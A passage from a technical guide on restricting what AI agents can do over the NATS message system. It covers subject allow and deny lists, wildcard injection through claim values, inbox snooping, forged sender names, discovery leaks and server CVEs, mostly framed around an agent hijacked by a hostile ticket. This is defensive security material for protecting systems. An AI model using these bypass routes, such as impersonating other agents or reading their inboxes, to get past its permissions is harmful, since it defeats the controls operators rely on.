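The product Solace Agent Mesh makes these checks in its own software instead of relying on NATS subjects. According to Solace's *RBAC Reference*, a role grants scopes, each made up of a category, a resource and a verb. For example, `agent:hr-bot:invoke` lets the holder use one agent, and `agent:*:invoke` covers all of them. A custom tool can require its own scope. If Acme ran triage7 on Solace Agent Mesh, it might make the refund tool require `tool:refund:invoke`.

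That requirement may have no effect. In Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, the sample role for ordinary users, `agent_user`, includes `tool:*:*`, which satisfies every requirement in the tool category. If Dana has that role, the refund tool's own requirement will not stop a request that triage7 makes for her. Solace tells administrators to remove the wildcard from the roles of any users these requirements should restrict.

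Giving Dana an additional, narrower role would not help, because Solace gives her the combined scopes of all her roles from the assignments file, the groups in her login token and its database. This is the same union problem that arises with subject patterns. The check also uses the scopes of the caller, whether Dana or someone else, so triage7 has no separate limit like R except the tools a developer configures on it. The safest course would be to leave the refund tool off the agent.

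Solace computes something close to an intersection for API keys. Each key belongs to a system user, an identity for unattended work, and has a fixed subset of that user's scopes. If the user's roles stop covering one of those scopes, the key loses it too.

Solace also uses system users for messages in shared Slack channels, so that an agent does not act there with the requester's private access. U then stands for the system user's rights. But the default system user can invoke every agent that does not require extra scopes, so this gives little protection unless an administrator creates a system user with fewer permissions.

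None of Solace's checks apply until an administrator turns them on. A new deployment gives every user permission to do everything. To restrict access, the administrator must select role-based control and enable a component called the trust manager. If the trust manager is off, the software allows everything without warning.

### Old memberships and accumulated roles

A signed claim records what was true when the issuer signed it. If Acme removes Dana from billing at 08:02, a token issued at 08:00 still includes her old rights. The NATS connection can also outlast the token. DSX Exchange checks these tokens only when a client connects, so to remove access, an operator must change the rule, wait for every copy of the callout service to load it, and then disconnect the client.

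Dataverket puts the delay at the token's lifetime plus the duration of the connection. With a five-minute token and an eight-hour connection, triage7 could keep its old permissions for just over eight hours. Dataverket nevertheless states that a token lifetime of about five minutes limits the worst case, which by its own formula is true only if something also closes the connection. Synadia, which publishes guidance on NATS, adds that the callout service must decide again when the client reconnects.

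Roles tend to multiply in two ways. One is that administrators put the workspace into the role's name, creating `billing-triager`, `research-triager` and so on. Acme's five roles and twenty workspaces would become a hundred role definitions, and correcting the triager role would mean editing twenty of them. With separate claims, Acme maintains five roles and twenty workspaces, and the issuer combines them.

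The other problem is that one principal can collect roles. Somebody gives triage7 a second role to clear a backlog, and nobody takes it away. A principal usually holds the union of its roles' permissions, so each added role can only enlarge R. Software can also cause this. In earlier releases of Solace, applying a configuration file could add roles to a system user but never remove them, so a role that an administrator had deleted from the file remained in force. The current version treats the file as the complete list and revokes any role not on it. Acme could avoid the problem for triage7 by allowing each agent one role per workspace and registering a second agent for a second job.

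### Wildcards in claim values

An issuer that computes permissions usually inserts a claim's value into a template such as `ws.{workspace}.tickets.new`. This is safe only if the value is a single ordinary token, because a dot, `*` or `>` in it changes what the pattern matches.

Suppose Acme lets employees create workspaces, choose their names and run agents in them. It gives the administrator of a workspace everything inside it, with the template `ws.{workspace}.>`. A careless or malicious choice of name can produce these results:

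| Template | Value | Resulting pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ws.{workspace}.tickets.new` | `*` | `ws.*.tickets.new` | New tickets in every workspace |
| `ws.{workspace}.>` | `billing.ledger` | `ws.billing.ledger.>` | Every ledger action in billing, including refunds |
| `ws.billing.drafts.{agent}` | `>` | `ws.billing.drafts.>` | Every draft in billing |
| `ws.{workspace}.tickets.new` | `>` | `ws.>.tickets.new` | None, because the pattern is invalid |

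In the second row, an employee with no access to billing creates a workspace called `billing.ledger`. The identity service correctly records that she administers it and signs the claim. When the issuer inserts the name into the pattern, the dot splits it into two tokens, and she can now issue refunds. Every signature is valid, but signing a value only shows who issued it and doesn't make it safe to insert into a pattern.

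The last row is harmless only because NATS rejects `>` anywhere but the final token. Checking that the finished pattern is valid would catch that case but not the other three, which are all valid. When Hanel added templates to the NATS server, the code checked only that the finished subject was valid, so an issuer should not count on the server to catch a bad value.

Another message broker, Mosquitto, had this flaw. It uses the MQTT protocol, in which `+` and `#` are wildcards and `/` separates the parts of a topic. Mosquitto (2017) disclosed in May that clients could bypass pattern-based access rules by setting their username or client ID to `#` or `+`. The flaw affected versions 0.15 to 1.4.11. Version 1.4.12 restricts clients that have `+`, `#` or `/` in their username or client ID.

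Acme's issuer can apply the same remedy by checking each value before it inserts it. In Python:

```python
import re

def subject_token(value):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_-]+", value):
        raise ValueError("claim value is not a safe subject token")
    return value
```

The function accepts only values made up of one or more letters, digits, underscores or dashes, the characters NATS recommends. It uses `fullmatch` to check the whole value, because a search for one allowed character anywhere in it would accept `billing.ledger`. All four values in the table fail the check.

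The issuer should refuse the connection when a value fails the check. It should not repair the value, because deleting the dot from `bill.ing` would produce `billing` and admit the agent to somebody else's workspace. The check has to cover every value that goes into a pattern, including the agent's name.

Acme can also keep user-chosen names out of subjects. If it generates an identifier such as `w-7f3a` for each workspace and uses the readable name only on screen, employees can name their workspaces anything they like without affecting anyone's permissions. The issuer should still run the check, in case an import or an older program supplies an identifier that Acme did not generate.

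## How NATS checks a subject permission

Acme's issuer produces two lists for triage7: the subjects it may publish to and the subjects it may subscribe to. The NATS server loads both lists when triage7 connects.

triage7 first asks to subscribe to `ws.billing.tickets.new`. The server finds that subject on the subscribe list and records the subscription, and from then on it sends triage7 a copy of every new ticket. When a ticket arrives, triage7 publishes a request on `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` to look up the customer. The server handles the request like this:

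1. It reads the subject, which comes before the body of the message.
2. It looks for a match on triage7's allow list for publishing.
3. It looks for a match on the deny list, if there is one. A match there overrides the allow list.
4. If the message passes, the server delivers it to every matching subscription. If not, the server drops it, logs a violation and sends triage7 an error.

These steps check whether triage7 may look up customers, but not which customer it looks up.

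### Allow and deny lists

A NATS client does everything by publishing or subscribing, so its publish and subscribe permission lists cover everything it can do. NATS has no separate admin role or resource type. The two lists are independent, so a user can have permission to publish to a subject it cannot subscribe to, or the reverse.

Once an operator writes an allow list, the server denies everything that is not on it. Without an allow list, the user can use every subject that no deny list covers. Small differences in a configuration file can therefore have opposite effects:

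| What the operator writes for a user | What the user may publish |
|---|---|
| No `permissions` block | Anything |
| Only a `subscribe` list | Anything |
| `publish: []` | Anything |
| `publish: { deny: [">"] }` | Nothing |
| `publish: { allow: ["ws.billing.>"] }` | Every billing subject and nothing else |
| The same allow list with `deny: ["ws.billing.ledger.refund"]` | Every billing subject except refunds |

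When an intersection is empty, Acme's issuer has to avoid the case in the third row. An operator can set `default_permissions` for users who have no permissions block of their own. The server never merges these defaults with a user's own block, so a user whose block limits only subscribing can still publish to any subject.

The same gaps appear in a working agent system called hyperhive, an open-source project that runs a group of Claude Code agents, each in its own container. A manager agent proposes configuration changes, and a human operator approves them. The agent iris writes in *we are the wired*, a post by six agents and their operator, that the group includes a review bot and a triage agent. The project uses NATS to connect its machines and central services, and some of its agents' functions also depend on NATS. The developers' notes are useful because they record how permissions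 behaved on a real server, although nobody outside the project has checked them.

According to hyperhive's *swarm-nats-auth* (2026), the component that issues these permissions, a NATS server admitted anonymous clients if its `authorization` block was empty or contained an empty list of users. At one stage, the component restricted publishing but not subscribing. The developers knew this, and hyperhive included only the credential's name in its notices about new credentials.

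### The permissions for triage7

triage7 needs four entries. In a server configuration file, its user entry would include this block, and a signed credential can carry the same lists:

```
permissions: {
  publish: {
    allow: [
      "ws.billing.ledger.lookup",
      "ws.billing.drafts.triage7"
    ]
  }
  subscribe: {
    allow: [
      "ws.billing.tickets.new",
      "_INBOX_triage7.>"
    ]
  }
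}
```

These are the results of five attempts:

| triage7 tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish to `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` | Allowed | The subject is on the publish list |
| Publish to `ws.billing.ledger.refund` | Refused | No entry on the publish list matches it |
| Publish to `ws.billing.tickets.new` | Refused | The subject is only on the subscribe list |
| Subscribe to `ws.*.tickets.new` | Refused | The pattern covers more than the permitted subject |
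| Subscribe to `_INBOX.>` | Refused | `_INBOX` and `_INBOX_triage7` are different tokens |

Nothing a customer writes in a ticket can change the second result. The third result also matters if a hostile ticket has taken over the model, because it means triage7 cannot plant false tickets for other programs to read.

NATS recommends a wildcard that fits the user's subjects over a list that somebody must remember to extend. In its example, a service with `orders.>` can publish `orders.refunded` the first time it needs to, while a service with a list of exact subjects gets an error. The wildcard may be reasonable for an ordinary service, but it would be a mistake for triage7 because it would give the agent permission for refunds before anyone had decided that it should have it. Acme should list exact subjects for triage7, add each one when the agent needs it, and accept the occasional error.

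When JetStream is on, permission to publish to `>`, the widest grant, also includes the subjects that control stored data.

### Private inboxes

NATS uses `_INBOX.>` in its example for a service that makes requests. If Acme copied that example for all its agents, a research agent called scout could subscribe to `_INBOX.>`. When triage7 looks up a customer, the ledger service publishes the record on triage7's inbox, and the server sends copies to both triage7 and scout, even though scout has no permission to use the billing ledger. The log shows no violation, because scout did nothing that its permissions forbid. An older edition of the NATS documentation warns about this and suggests a narrower prefix or separate accounts.

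NATS by Example's *Permissions in Authentication and Authorization* gives each of two routers its own narrower prefix, such as `_INBOX_router001`. The operator has to set the prefix in both the user's permissions and the client's settings. If Acme sets it only in the permissions, triage7's library will still try to subscribe under `_INBOX`, the server will refuse the subscription, and every lookup will time out.

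The underscore in `_INBOX_triage7.>` makes the prefix a single token, so a program with the old `_INBOX.>` permission can't read triage7's replies. It could if the subject were `_INBOX.triage7.>`, where the prefix is two tokens. A program that may subscribe to `>` can read replies in either form, so the inbox is private only if every other program in the account has a subscribe list.

### Permission to answer

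The ledger service must publish replies to each requester's inbox, but those subjects can't be known in advance. With `allow_responses` set, the server records the reply subject of each request it delivers to the service and lets the service publish there.

```
permissions: {
  subscribe: { allow: ["ws.billing.ledger.*"] }
  allow_responses: { max: 5, expires: "1m" }
}
```

These limits, taken from a NATS example, let the service send up to five replies to each request within one minute. If the operator writes `allow_responses: true` instead, the service can send one reply to each request. Either setting blocks all other publishing except to subjects on an explicit allow list.

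triage7 only asks questions, so it doesn't need this permission. An agent that answers them does. In hyperhive's *swarm-nats-auth* (2026), a controller can ask an agent to stop what it is doing. Only the controller may publish on the agent's control subject, and the agent may subscribe to it and reply with whether it stopped. The agent cannot use that permission to start a conversation of its own.

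### Queue groups

One triager may be too slow for Acme's tickets. Several agents can subscribe to the same subject as a queue group, and the server then gives each message to only one of them. An operator can limit an agent to the group by writing the group's name after the subject:

```
subscribe: { allow: ["ws.billing.tickets.new triagers", "_INBOX_triage7.>"] }
```

triage7 can now receive tickets only as a member of `triagers`. If it tries to subscribe without naming the group, which would bring it a copy of every ticket, the server refuses.

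Membership of a queue group also needs to be controlled because each agent that joins takes a share of the messages from the other members. A test agent that joined `triagers` by mistake would take real tickets. The NATS documentation includes an example that lets users subscribe to a subject but bars them from any queue group whose name matches `*.prod`.

### Stored messages and keys

Acme could use JetStream to keep new tickets in a stream, a stored sequence of messages, so that triage7 can catch up after a restart. To read the stream, triage7 publishes requests on subjects that begin with `$JS.API` instead of subscribing to `ws.billing.tickets.new`, and the server sends the stored tickets to its inbox. triage7's permission to read live tickets therefore has no effect on its access to stored ones. An agent with no access to the live subject could read the whole stream if it had the right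 `$JS.API` permissions.

The same applies to JetStream's key-value stores, which NATS calls buckets. Suppose Acme's agents record their progress in a bucket called `status`, which JetStream keeps in a stream called `KV_status`. All these operations need permission to *publish*, including the reads:

| Operation | Subject |
|---|---|
| Write the key `triage7` | `$KV.status.triage7` |
| Read the key `triage7` | `$JS.API.DIRECT.GET.KV_status.$KV.status.triage7` |
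| List the keys, or watch them for changes | `$JS.API.CONSUMER.CREATE.KV_status`, with or without further tokens |

NATS by Example ran this with the two routers. The first wrote a temperature under its own key and read it back. When the second tried to read that key, the server reported a publishing violation, because a client reads a key by publishing a request.

A client also needs some permissions before it can reach the data. hyperhive's clients hung without `$JS.API.INFO`, which they request on connecting, and `$JS.API.STREAM.NAMES`, which they use to find the stream behind a bucket. The second permission lets a client list every stream name in its account, so stream names should not reveal anything sensitive.

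Listing and watching rely on a consumer, JetStream's record of what a reader wants and how far it has got. In September 2026, hyperhive's dashboard returned a 503 error, meaning that the service was unavailable, because its controller had no permission to read a bucket of agent statuses. In fixing this, hyperhive granted two forms of the subject for creating a consumer:

```
$JS.API.CONSUMER.CREATE.KV_agent-status
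$JS.API.CONSUMER.CREATE.KV_agent-status.>
```

Both lines are needed. The client library lists keys with a temporary consumer, and the request to create one ends at the bucket's name. The second line doesn't cover that request because `>` must match at least one token. Without the first line, the client times out and the dashboard shows the same error.

A test can also miss a mistaken grant if it tries only one of the two forms. One of hyperhive's tests was meant to prove that a machine could not create consumers on a bucket that held agents' resource limits, but it tried only the short form. According to hyperhive's notes, the test would have passed even with a mistaken grant ending in `.>`. The developers added the longer forms to the test.

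Permission to create a consumer is also broad. With the short form, the reader states which keys it wants in the body of the request, where the server's permission check does not look. hyperhive concluded that a machine allowed to watch its own key could watch every key in the bucket, and gave each machine a separate bucket. There is also a longer form of the request that puts the reader's filter in the subject, and hyperhive uses it where agents read their own tasks from a shared stream. For triage7 and a stream called `TICKETS`, the equivalent would be three entries on the publish list:

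```
$JS.API.CONSUMER.CREATE.TICKETS.triage7.ws.billing.tickets.new
$JS.API.CONSUMER.MSG.NEXT.TICKETS.triage7
$JS.ACK.TICKETS.triage7.>
```

The first entry lets triage7 create a consumer for new billing tickets only, the second lets it fetch the next ticket, and the third lets it confirm that it has dealt with a ticket. Acme could create the consumer itself and leave out the first entry. Either way, triage7 no longer needs to subscribe to the live subject.

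Rearranging the data is often the simplest way to narrow a permission. hyperhive's agents used to find their human operators by listing the keys of a bucket, which required a consumer. The controller now writes the whole list of operators under one key, so each agent only needs permission to read that key.

### How denials look to an agent

When triage7 publishes to the refund subject, the server sends back this error and keeps the connection open:

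```
Permissions Violation for Publish to "ws.billing.ledger.refund"
```

Retrying won't help until somebody changes the permissions, so triage7's code should treat the error as final and tell Dana. The code also has to listen for the error, which arrives separately from the publish call. Some client libraries only log it, and others raise it on the next operation. If Acme had left the drafts subject off triage7's list, the agent could publish a draft, see no error and tell Dana that the reply was ready, although the server had dropped the draft.

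A refused request is harder to recognise because triage7 waits until its time limit runs out, just as it would if the ledger were slow. An agent that retries on every timeout will keep sending a request that can never succeed. Refused calls for stored data time out too, since every JetStream call is a request. With the `nats` command-line tool, a refused `nats stream info` ends in `context deadline exceeded`, with no mention of permissions.

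A request can also time out after the service has done the work. If the server accepts the request but refuses the subscription to the inbox, the service acts on the request and only the reply is lost. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if the program that issues Dana's refunds had this fault, every retry could pay the customer again. Each refund request should carry an identifier that the ledger service uses to recognise a repeat.

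Exit codes can also mislead agents that run shell commands. In the example from NATS, when the server refuses the inbox for `nats req`, the command times out and exits with code 0, which normally means success. A model that sees this code and no error may well conclude that the request worked.

A wildcard subscription can hide a denial. Suppose Acme has an agent that writes a daily billing summary, and it is allowed to subscribe to `ws.billing.>` but denied `ws.billing.audit.>`. If the agent subscribes to `ws.billing.audit.entry`, it gets an error. If it subscribes to `ws.billing.>`, the server accepts the subscription but leaves out the audit messages, without notifying the agent or logging the omission. The agent might then report that there were no audit entries that day. Acme should give such an agent an allow list without overlapping denials, because the server returns an error if a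 subscription is broader than the allow list.

Client code can hide a denial too. hyperhive added a watch on a bucket without granting the permission for it. The server refused the request, but the code converted the error into "no value", so the feature never ran and nobody saw a failure.

Except in the wildcard case, the server logs each violation with the user and the subject, for example `Publish Violation - Subject "ws.billing.ledger.refund"`. triage7 has no reason to attempt a refund, so that line points to a bug or a hostile ticket, and Acme should set an alert for it.

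### Flaws in the server's checks

These rules protect Acme only if the server applies them correctly, and in several releases it did not. NATS's *missing access controls for JS API in multi-tenancy* (2025) describes one of the more serious flaws, CVE-2025-30215. Some JetStream management requests lacked access checks, so a user with management permissions in one account could act on streams in any other account. At least one request could destroy data, though none revealed stream contents. An agent with permission for `$JS.API.>` could have sent all of these requests, while an agent limited to the exact subjects for reading its own stream should not have been able to send them.

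The NATS server has repeatedly had flaws in how it handles denials. NATS's index of advisories lists a case from 2022 in which the server did not enforce them. In June 2026, NATS disclosed the wildcard flaw mentioned earlier, which arose when a subscription partly overlapped a wildcard denial. On the same day, it disclosed that a user whose permissions also included denials for particular queues could get around a denial by subscribing as part of a queue group. Lutra Security's *NATS Server* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-58251* (2026) list these two flaws with a severity of 6.5 out of 10. Exploiting either flaw requires valid credentials, which every agent has. triage7's block has no deny lists, so neither flaw would have affected it.

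A narrow allow list did not protect against a flaw in message tracing. A NATS server can report a message's route to a subject named in the message's headers, but NATS found that the server did not check whether the sender had permission to publish to that subject. triage7's connection could have directed a trace report to `ws.billing.ledger.refund`. The sender could not choose the report's contents, so a ledger service that validates its input would have rejected it. NATS disclosed in June that the first fix missed messages arriving from other servers over leafnode connections.

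Other flaws depend on features that triage7 does not use. NATS fixed one that let a user with permission to restore one stream from a backup overwrite other streams. Two more affected clients that connect over MQTT. NATS had not applied permissions to subjects under `$MQTT`, and it had delivered stored messages to subscribers whose deny lists covered the messages' subjects.

| Advisory | Affected versions | Fixed in |
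|---|---|---|
| 2025-01, JetStream management (CVE-2025-30215) | 2.2.0 up to the fixes | 2.10.27, 2.11.1 |
| 2026-07, MQTT permissions (CVE-2026-33217) | All before the fixes | 2.11.15, 2.12.6 |
| 2026-12, stream restore (CVE-2026-33222) | All before the fixes | 2.11.15, 2.12.6 |
| 2026-15, message tracing (CVE-2026-33249) | All before the fixes | 2.11.15, 2.12.6 |
| 2026-17, wildcard denials (CVE-2026-58252) | 2.11.15, 2.12.6 and below | 2.11.16, 2.12.7, 2.14.0 |
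| 2026-18, queue groups (CVE-2026-58251) | 2.11.15, 2.12.6 and below | 2.11.16, 2.12.7, 2.14.0 |
| 2026-20, tracing over leafnodes | Versions with the incomplete fix | 2.12.12, 2.14.3 |
| 2026-26, stored MQTT messages | 2.12.11, 2.14.2 and below | 2.12.12, 2.14.3 |

Acme needs version 2.12.12 or 2.14.3, or a later release in either line, to get all these fixes. It can't stay on 2.11, because NATS's *Find release information* lists that line's last release as 2.11.17, from April 2026, two months before the June disclosures.

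## Arranging subjects and accounts around workspaces

A NATS permission can separate two actions only if their subjects differ. Acme can let triage7 look up customers and stop it from issuing refunds because `lookup` and `refund` are different words in the subject. If the ledger service took every request on `ws.billing.ledger.request` and read the action from the message body, Acme would have to grant both actions or neither. The placement of the dots also matters, because a wildcard matches only whole tokens, which are the parts between dots.

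### A slash or a dot

hyperhive's developers ran into this limit in 2026. They call a machine and its agents a hive, and every hive records the state of its agents in one shared bucket, `agent-status`. The key for each agent used to be `{hive}/{agent}`, for example `north/iris` for the agent iris on a hive called north (an invented name). A client writes a key by publishing to `$KV.agent-status.` followed by the key. A slash has no special meaning in a subject, so NATS treats `north/iris` as a single token, and no wildcard can match just the part before the slash.

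According to hyperhive's notes, this left the developers with two possible grants. They could list one exact subject per agent, but then the service that issues permissions would need an up-to-date roster of every agent, which they wanted to avoid. Or they could grant the whole bucket, which would let any hive overwrite the status of another hive's agents. In September they changed the key to `{hive}.{agent}`, which made a better grant possible:

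| Key | Permission to publish | What hive north can write |
|---|---|---|
| `north/iris` | `$KV.agent-status.north/iris` | The status of iris |
| `north/iris` | `$KV.agent-status.*` | The status of every agent on every hive |
| `north.iris` | `$KV.agent-status.north.*` | The status of every agent on north |

The issuer needs only the hive's name to fill in the last pattern, which stays correct when somebody adds an agent. Each hive also needed permission to look up and create the bucket, because the client opens it before writing. Any program with north's credential can still write a false status for iris, because the pattern separates hives but not agents.

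A few days earlier, the developers had made a similar change to deployment messages. All hives had shared one subject, and each hive picked out its own messages by a name in the body. hyperhive now puts the hive's name only in the subject, because a second copy in the body might not match. Each hive subscribes to its own subject and no longer has to filter messages.

A subject token is worth adding if some principal should have access to one of its values and not to another. Otherwise, a single subject can be simpler. hyperhive used to announce updates to its shared knowledge on a separate subject for each hive. The messages were empty and meant the same thing to every hive, so hyperhive replaced them with one message on one subject. This also removed a wildcard permission and a loop over the list of hives.

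Operators should settle these subject names early. Synadia's *How to Design NATS Subject Hierarchies (Patterns, Pitfalls & Best Practices)* calls subject design the hardest NATS decision to reverse, because every publisher and subscriber has the names in its code. Token order also affects which subjects a wildcard matches. Acme puts the workspace near the front, so `ws.billing.>` matches every subject in the billing workspace. If its subjects began with a category instead, as in `tickets.billing.new` and `ledger.billing.lookup`, the pattern would be `*.billing.>`, which also matches any unrelated subject whose second token is `billing`.

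### The sender's name in the subject

A NATS subscriber cannot normally see who published a message. When Dana and triage7 both send requests on `ws.billing.ledger.lookup`, the ledger service cannot reliably determine who sent each one. A name in the message body would not prove the sender's identity, because triage7 could write Dana's name.

agent.ceo, a commercial platform for running agents, documents a design with this weakness. In agent.ceo's *Multi-Tenant Agent Orchestration* (2026), an agent assigns a task by publishing to a subject that names the organisation and the recipient. The sender's name is in a body field called `fromAgent`. In the sample configuration, all of an organisation's agents also share one NATS login, so the server has no way to tell them apart either. If a hostile document took over one agent, that agent could send the others tasks in their manager's name.

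Cotal, an open standard for teams of agents on NATS, puts the sender in the subject. Its word for a workspace is a space. A direct message from one agent to another has this form:

```
cotal.{space}.inst.{target}.{sender}
```

In Farah and Jonscher (2026), in *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents in Real Time on NATS and JetStream*, Cotal's creators explain that the server checks the last token against the agent's JWT and refuses a message with the wrong name before anyone reads it. An ordinary publish permission is enough to do this. If triage7 worked in a Cotal space called billing, its rule for direct messages would be:

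```
publish: { allow: ["cotal.billing.inst.*.triage7"] }
```

The asterisk lets triage7 choose the recipient, but the last token must be its own name. These are the results of four attempts:

| triage7 publishes to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `cotal.billing.inst.dana.triage7` | Allowed | The sender is triage7 |
| `cotal.billing.inst.dana.scout` | Refused | The last token names another agent |
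| `cotal.billing.inst.dana.scout.triage7` | Refused | `*` cannot match two tokens |
| `cotal.research.inst.scout.triage7` | Refused | The rule covers only the billing space |

The server rejects the forged message in the second row with `Permissions Violation for Publish to "cotal.billing.inst.dana.scout"`, and Dana receives nothing. If an operator shortened the rule to `cotal.billing.inst.>`, triage7 could put any name at the end of the subject.

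The program that receives a message has to take the sender's name from the subject and ignore any name in the body. `triage7` at the end of the subject shows only that the message came over a connection with triage7's credential. A hostile ticket may still have influenced what the agent wrote.

Cotal also restricts what an agent can receive. Each agent reads its direct messages through a JetStream consumer that someone else created for it. Farah and Jonscher write that the agent can attach to this consumer but cannot recreate it or point it at another agent's messages. According to Cotal's project description, users still have to trust the message server and anyone with operator or admin credentials, and direct messages have no end-to-end encryption to protect them from these parties. Cotal also has a mode without authentication for experiments on a single machine. These descriptions of Cotal's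 security come from its own developers, who build it with teams of agents that use it.

Acme already ends its drafts subject with the agent's name. If the ledger service needs to identify the agent behind each lookup, Acme can end the lookup subject the same way. triage7 would publish on `ws.billing.ledger.lookup.triage7`, and the service would subscribe to `ws.billing.ledger.lookup.*`.

### Answers in another agent's name

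The Synadia Agent Protocol, which Connolly's post introduced, uses subjects of the form `agents.{verb}.{agent}.{owner}.{name}`. The `{agent}` token gives the kind of agent, for example `cc` for Claude Code. The pattern has no place for a workspace, but Acme could use the owner token for it. triage7 would then receive prompts on `agents.prompt.triager.billing.triage7`. A conversation runs like this:

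1. The caller publishes a request on `$SRV.INFO.agents`. Every agent that receives it replies with a description of itself and the subject on which it takes prompts.
2. The caller publishes a prompt on that subject.
3. The agent sends an acknowledgement to the caller's inbox, then its answer in one or more parts, and finally an empty message to mark the end.

All five tokens describe the agent that receives the prompt, so the subject does not identify the sender. The protocol also adds no security of its own, so another agent could subscribe to triage7's prompt subject unless that agent's NATS permissions prevent it. The protocol puts instances of the same agent in a queue group called `agents`. If the other agent joined this group, it would receive some of triage7's prompts. If it subscribed outside the group, it would receive a copy of every prompt, including the address of the caller's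 inbox. Either way, it could send the caller an answer that appears to come from triage7.

To prevent this, Acme has to write a rule for each place where an agent speaks under its own name. triage7 would need these permissions in addition to the ones for its tickets, lookups and drafts:

```
permissions: {
  publish: {
    allow: ["agents.hb.triager.billing.triage7"]
  }
  subscribe: {
    allow: [
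      "agents.prompt.triager.billing.triage7 agents",
      "agents.status.triager.billing.triage7 agents",
      "$SRV.PING.agents",
      "$SRV.INFO.agents",
      "_INBOX_triage7.>"
    ]
  }
  allow_responses: { max: 1000, expires: "15m" }
}
```

The publish entry is for heartbeats, short messages that an agent sends every 30 seconds by default to show that it is running. No other agent has this entry, so none can make triage7 appear to be running after it has stopped. The first two subscribe entries let triage7 receive its own prompts and status requests, but only as a member of the queue group. Every other agent needs a similar list with its own name in it, because an agent with `agents.>` on its subscribe list could read every agent's prompts.

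`allow_responses` lets triage7 answer its prompts. The one-reply form, `allow_responses: true`, would not work because the acknowledgement would use up the single reply. The limits of 1,000 messages and 15 minutes are guesses that Acme should adjust to its longest answers. If an answer exceeds either limit, the server drops the rest, including the empty message at the end. The caller then waits until it times out. The protocol recommends a timeout of 60 seconds without a new message.

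Callers' permissions need limits too. If only Dana may publish on triage7's prompt subject, triage7's prompts must come from her. The protocol also lets an agent interrupt its answer to ask the caller a question, such as whether it may go ahead with an action. The agent puts the reply address in the body of its question, but `allow_responses` covers only addresses in a message's reply field, so Dana's connection needs explicit permission to publish to triage7's inbox. Acme should give this permission to as few principals as possible, since anyone who has it and learns the address could approve the action in Dana's place.

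Subject permissions cannot stop an agent from giving a false description of itself in step 1. Callers must use the prompt subject in an agent's description rather than construct it themselves, which lets operators move agents without breaking callers. But scout can also answer `$SRV.INFO.agents` with triage7's name and scout's own prompt subject, and the server lets the answer through because it does not check descriptions. Acme could require all its agents to use the default subject pattern and have callers reject any description that does not match its prompt subject. Dana's client would then reject scout's answer because it gives triage7's name with a prompt subject that ends in `scout`.

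### What discovery reveals

Synadia points out in its launch post that a single request on `$SRV.INFO.agents` lists every agent on the system. Each description includes the agent's type, owner and prompt subject, the largest message it accepts, and whether it takes attachments. A subscription to `agents.hb.*.*.*` also shows when each agent starts and stops. A customer who had taken over triage7 with a hostile ticket could use this information to find further targets.

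triage7 never needs to look for other agents. The permissions above let it answer discovery requests but not send them, and it cannot read other agents' heartbeats. For a principal that does need discovery, heartbeats are easy to limit by workspace, because `agents.hb.*.billing.*` covers only billing. Discovery requests have no such token. Agents in every workspace listen on the same `$SRV.INFO.agents`, so within one NATS account a caller can query all of them or none.

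Since releasing the protocol, Synadia has opened a preview of a hosted product, Agent Fabric, that adds some of the missing agent identity. According to Synadia's *Every agent, connected*, its agents sign every prompt they send, and the product checks the signature before the receiving agent reads the prompt. That would show triage7 who is asking. The claim covers only prompts, so customers should ask Synadia how it protects answers and descriptions. Companies that want to run the product themselves have to wait until early next year.

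### A prefix or an account for each workspace

So far, Acme's workspaces have shared one NATS account, separated only by the second token of each subject. The alternative is to give each workspace its own account. NATS's *Accounts and multitenancy* describes an account as a tenant with its own subject space. A message published on `tickets.new` in one account therefore doesn't reach subscribers to `tickets.new` in another.

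agent.ceo's 2026 design uses prefixes. Each customer organisation may publish and subscribe under `org.{organisation}.>`, and a few subjects under `platform` are common to all. The vendor presents this as a way to prevent access between customers, but its sample configuration contains a mistake. It denies subscriptions to `org.*.internal.>` in order to block other organisations' internal messages. The asterisk also matches the organisation's own name, and a denial overrides an allowance, so no organisation would receive its own internal messages. The denial is also unnecessary, because the allow list already leaves out other organisations' subjects.

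This mistake blocks too much, so somebody would probably notice it, but one that allows too much could go unnoticed for a long time. If an operator writes `org.>` instead of `org.{organisation}.>` in a customer's permissions, that customer can read every customer's messages, and the server logs no violation.

*Multi-Tenant Agent Isolation* (agent.ceo, 2027) describes giving each customer a separate account. In its example, subscribing to `tasks.>` on a shared bus, instead of to a subject that names the customer, could expose every customer's tasks. With separate accounts, the same subscription would return only the subscribing customer's tasks. The post also reports hundreds of blocked test attacks, but the post and the results are dated January 2027, which is still months away, so the results are not evidence that the design works.

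Cotal combines the two methods by giving each space its own NATS account and keeping the space's name in every subject. agent.ceo's account design does the same with the customer's name. The repetition is useful if somebody puts triage7's credential in the research account by mistake, because the credential's permissions still allow only billing subjects, so it can reach nothing there.

An account does not separate the agents inside it. agent.ceo reports that, in April 2026, a badly configured test environment let its marketing agent read its CTO agent's task queue. Both agents belonged to the same organisation, so giving each organisation its own account would not have prevented this. Acme needs a permission list for triage7 in either design, because the refund subject is in billing too.

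The boundary also depends on the server's code, as the JetStream management flaw that NATS fixed in 2025 showed.

### Sharing between accounts

Suppose the billing ledger service has to know whenever research approves a payment to a study participant. If both workspaces are in one account, Acme adds `ws.research.payments.approved` to the service's subscribe list. If they are in separate accounts, the research account has to offer the subject and the billing account has to request it. NATS's *Cross-account* calls the offer an export and the request an import.

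There are two kinds of export. A stream export sends messages one way and has nothing to do with the streams that JetStream stores. A service export carries a request to the owning account and the reply back. The payment notices need a stream export:

```
accounts {
  BILLING: {
    jetstream: enabled
    users: [
      # triage7, dana-billing and the ledger service
    ]
    imports: [
      { stream: { account: RESEARCH,
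                  subject: "ws.research.payments.approved" } }
    ]
  }
  RESEARCH: {
    jetstream: enabled
    users: [
      # scout and dana-research
    ]
    exports: [
      { stream: "ws.research.payments.approved",
        accounts: [BILLING] }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `accounts` entry restricts the export to billing. Without that entry, any account on the server could import the notices. Each principal inside billing still needs permission to subscribe, and triage7 does not receive the notices because it lacks that permission.

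The main advantage for an auditor is that the `exports` list shows everything that can leave an account. With prefixes, the auditor would have to check every principal's permissions and work out what each wildcard covers. But an export can be too broad. If research exported `ws.research.>`, billing could import everything in the workspace.

An export without a matching import does nothing and produces no error. An import without a matching export stops the server from starting, at least when the accounts are in its configuration file. Larger deployments usually keep accounts in signed JWTs, where the server does not make this check. Synadia warns that routine changes, such as replacing a signing key or editing an export, can then break a working import without any error. The ledger service would stop receiving payment notices, and it could take days for anyone to realise.

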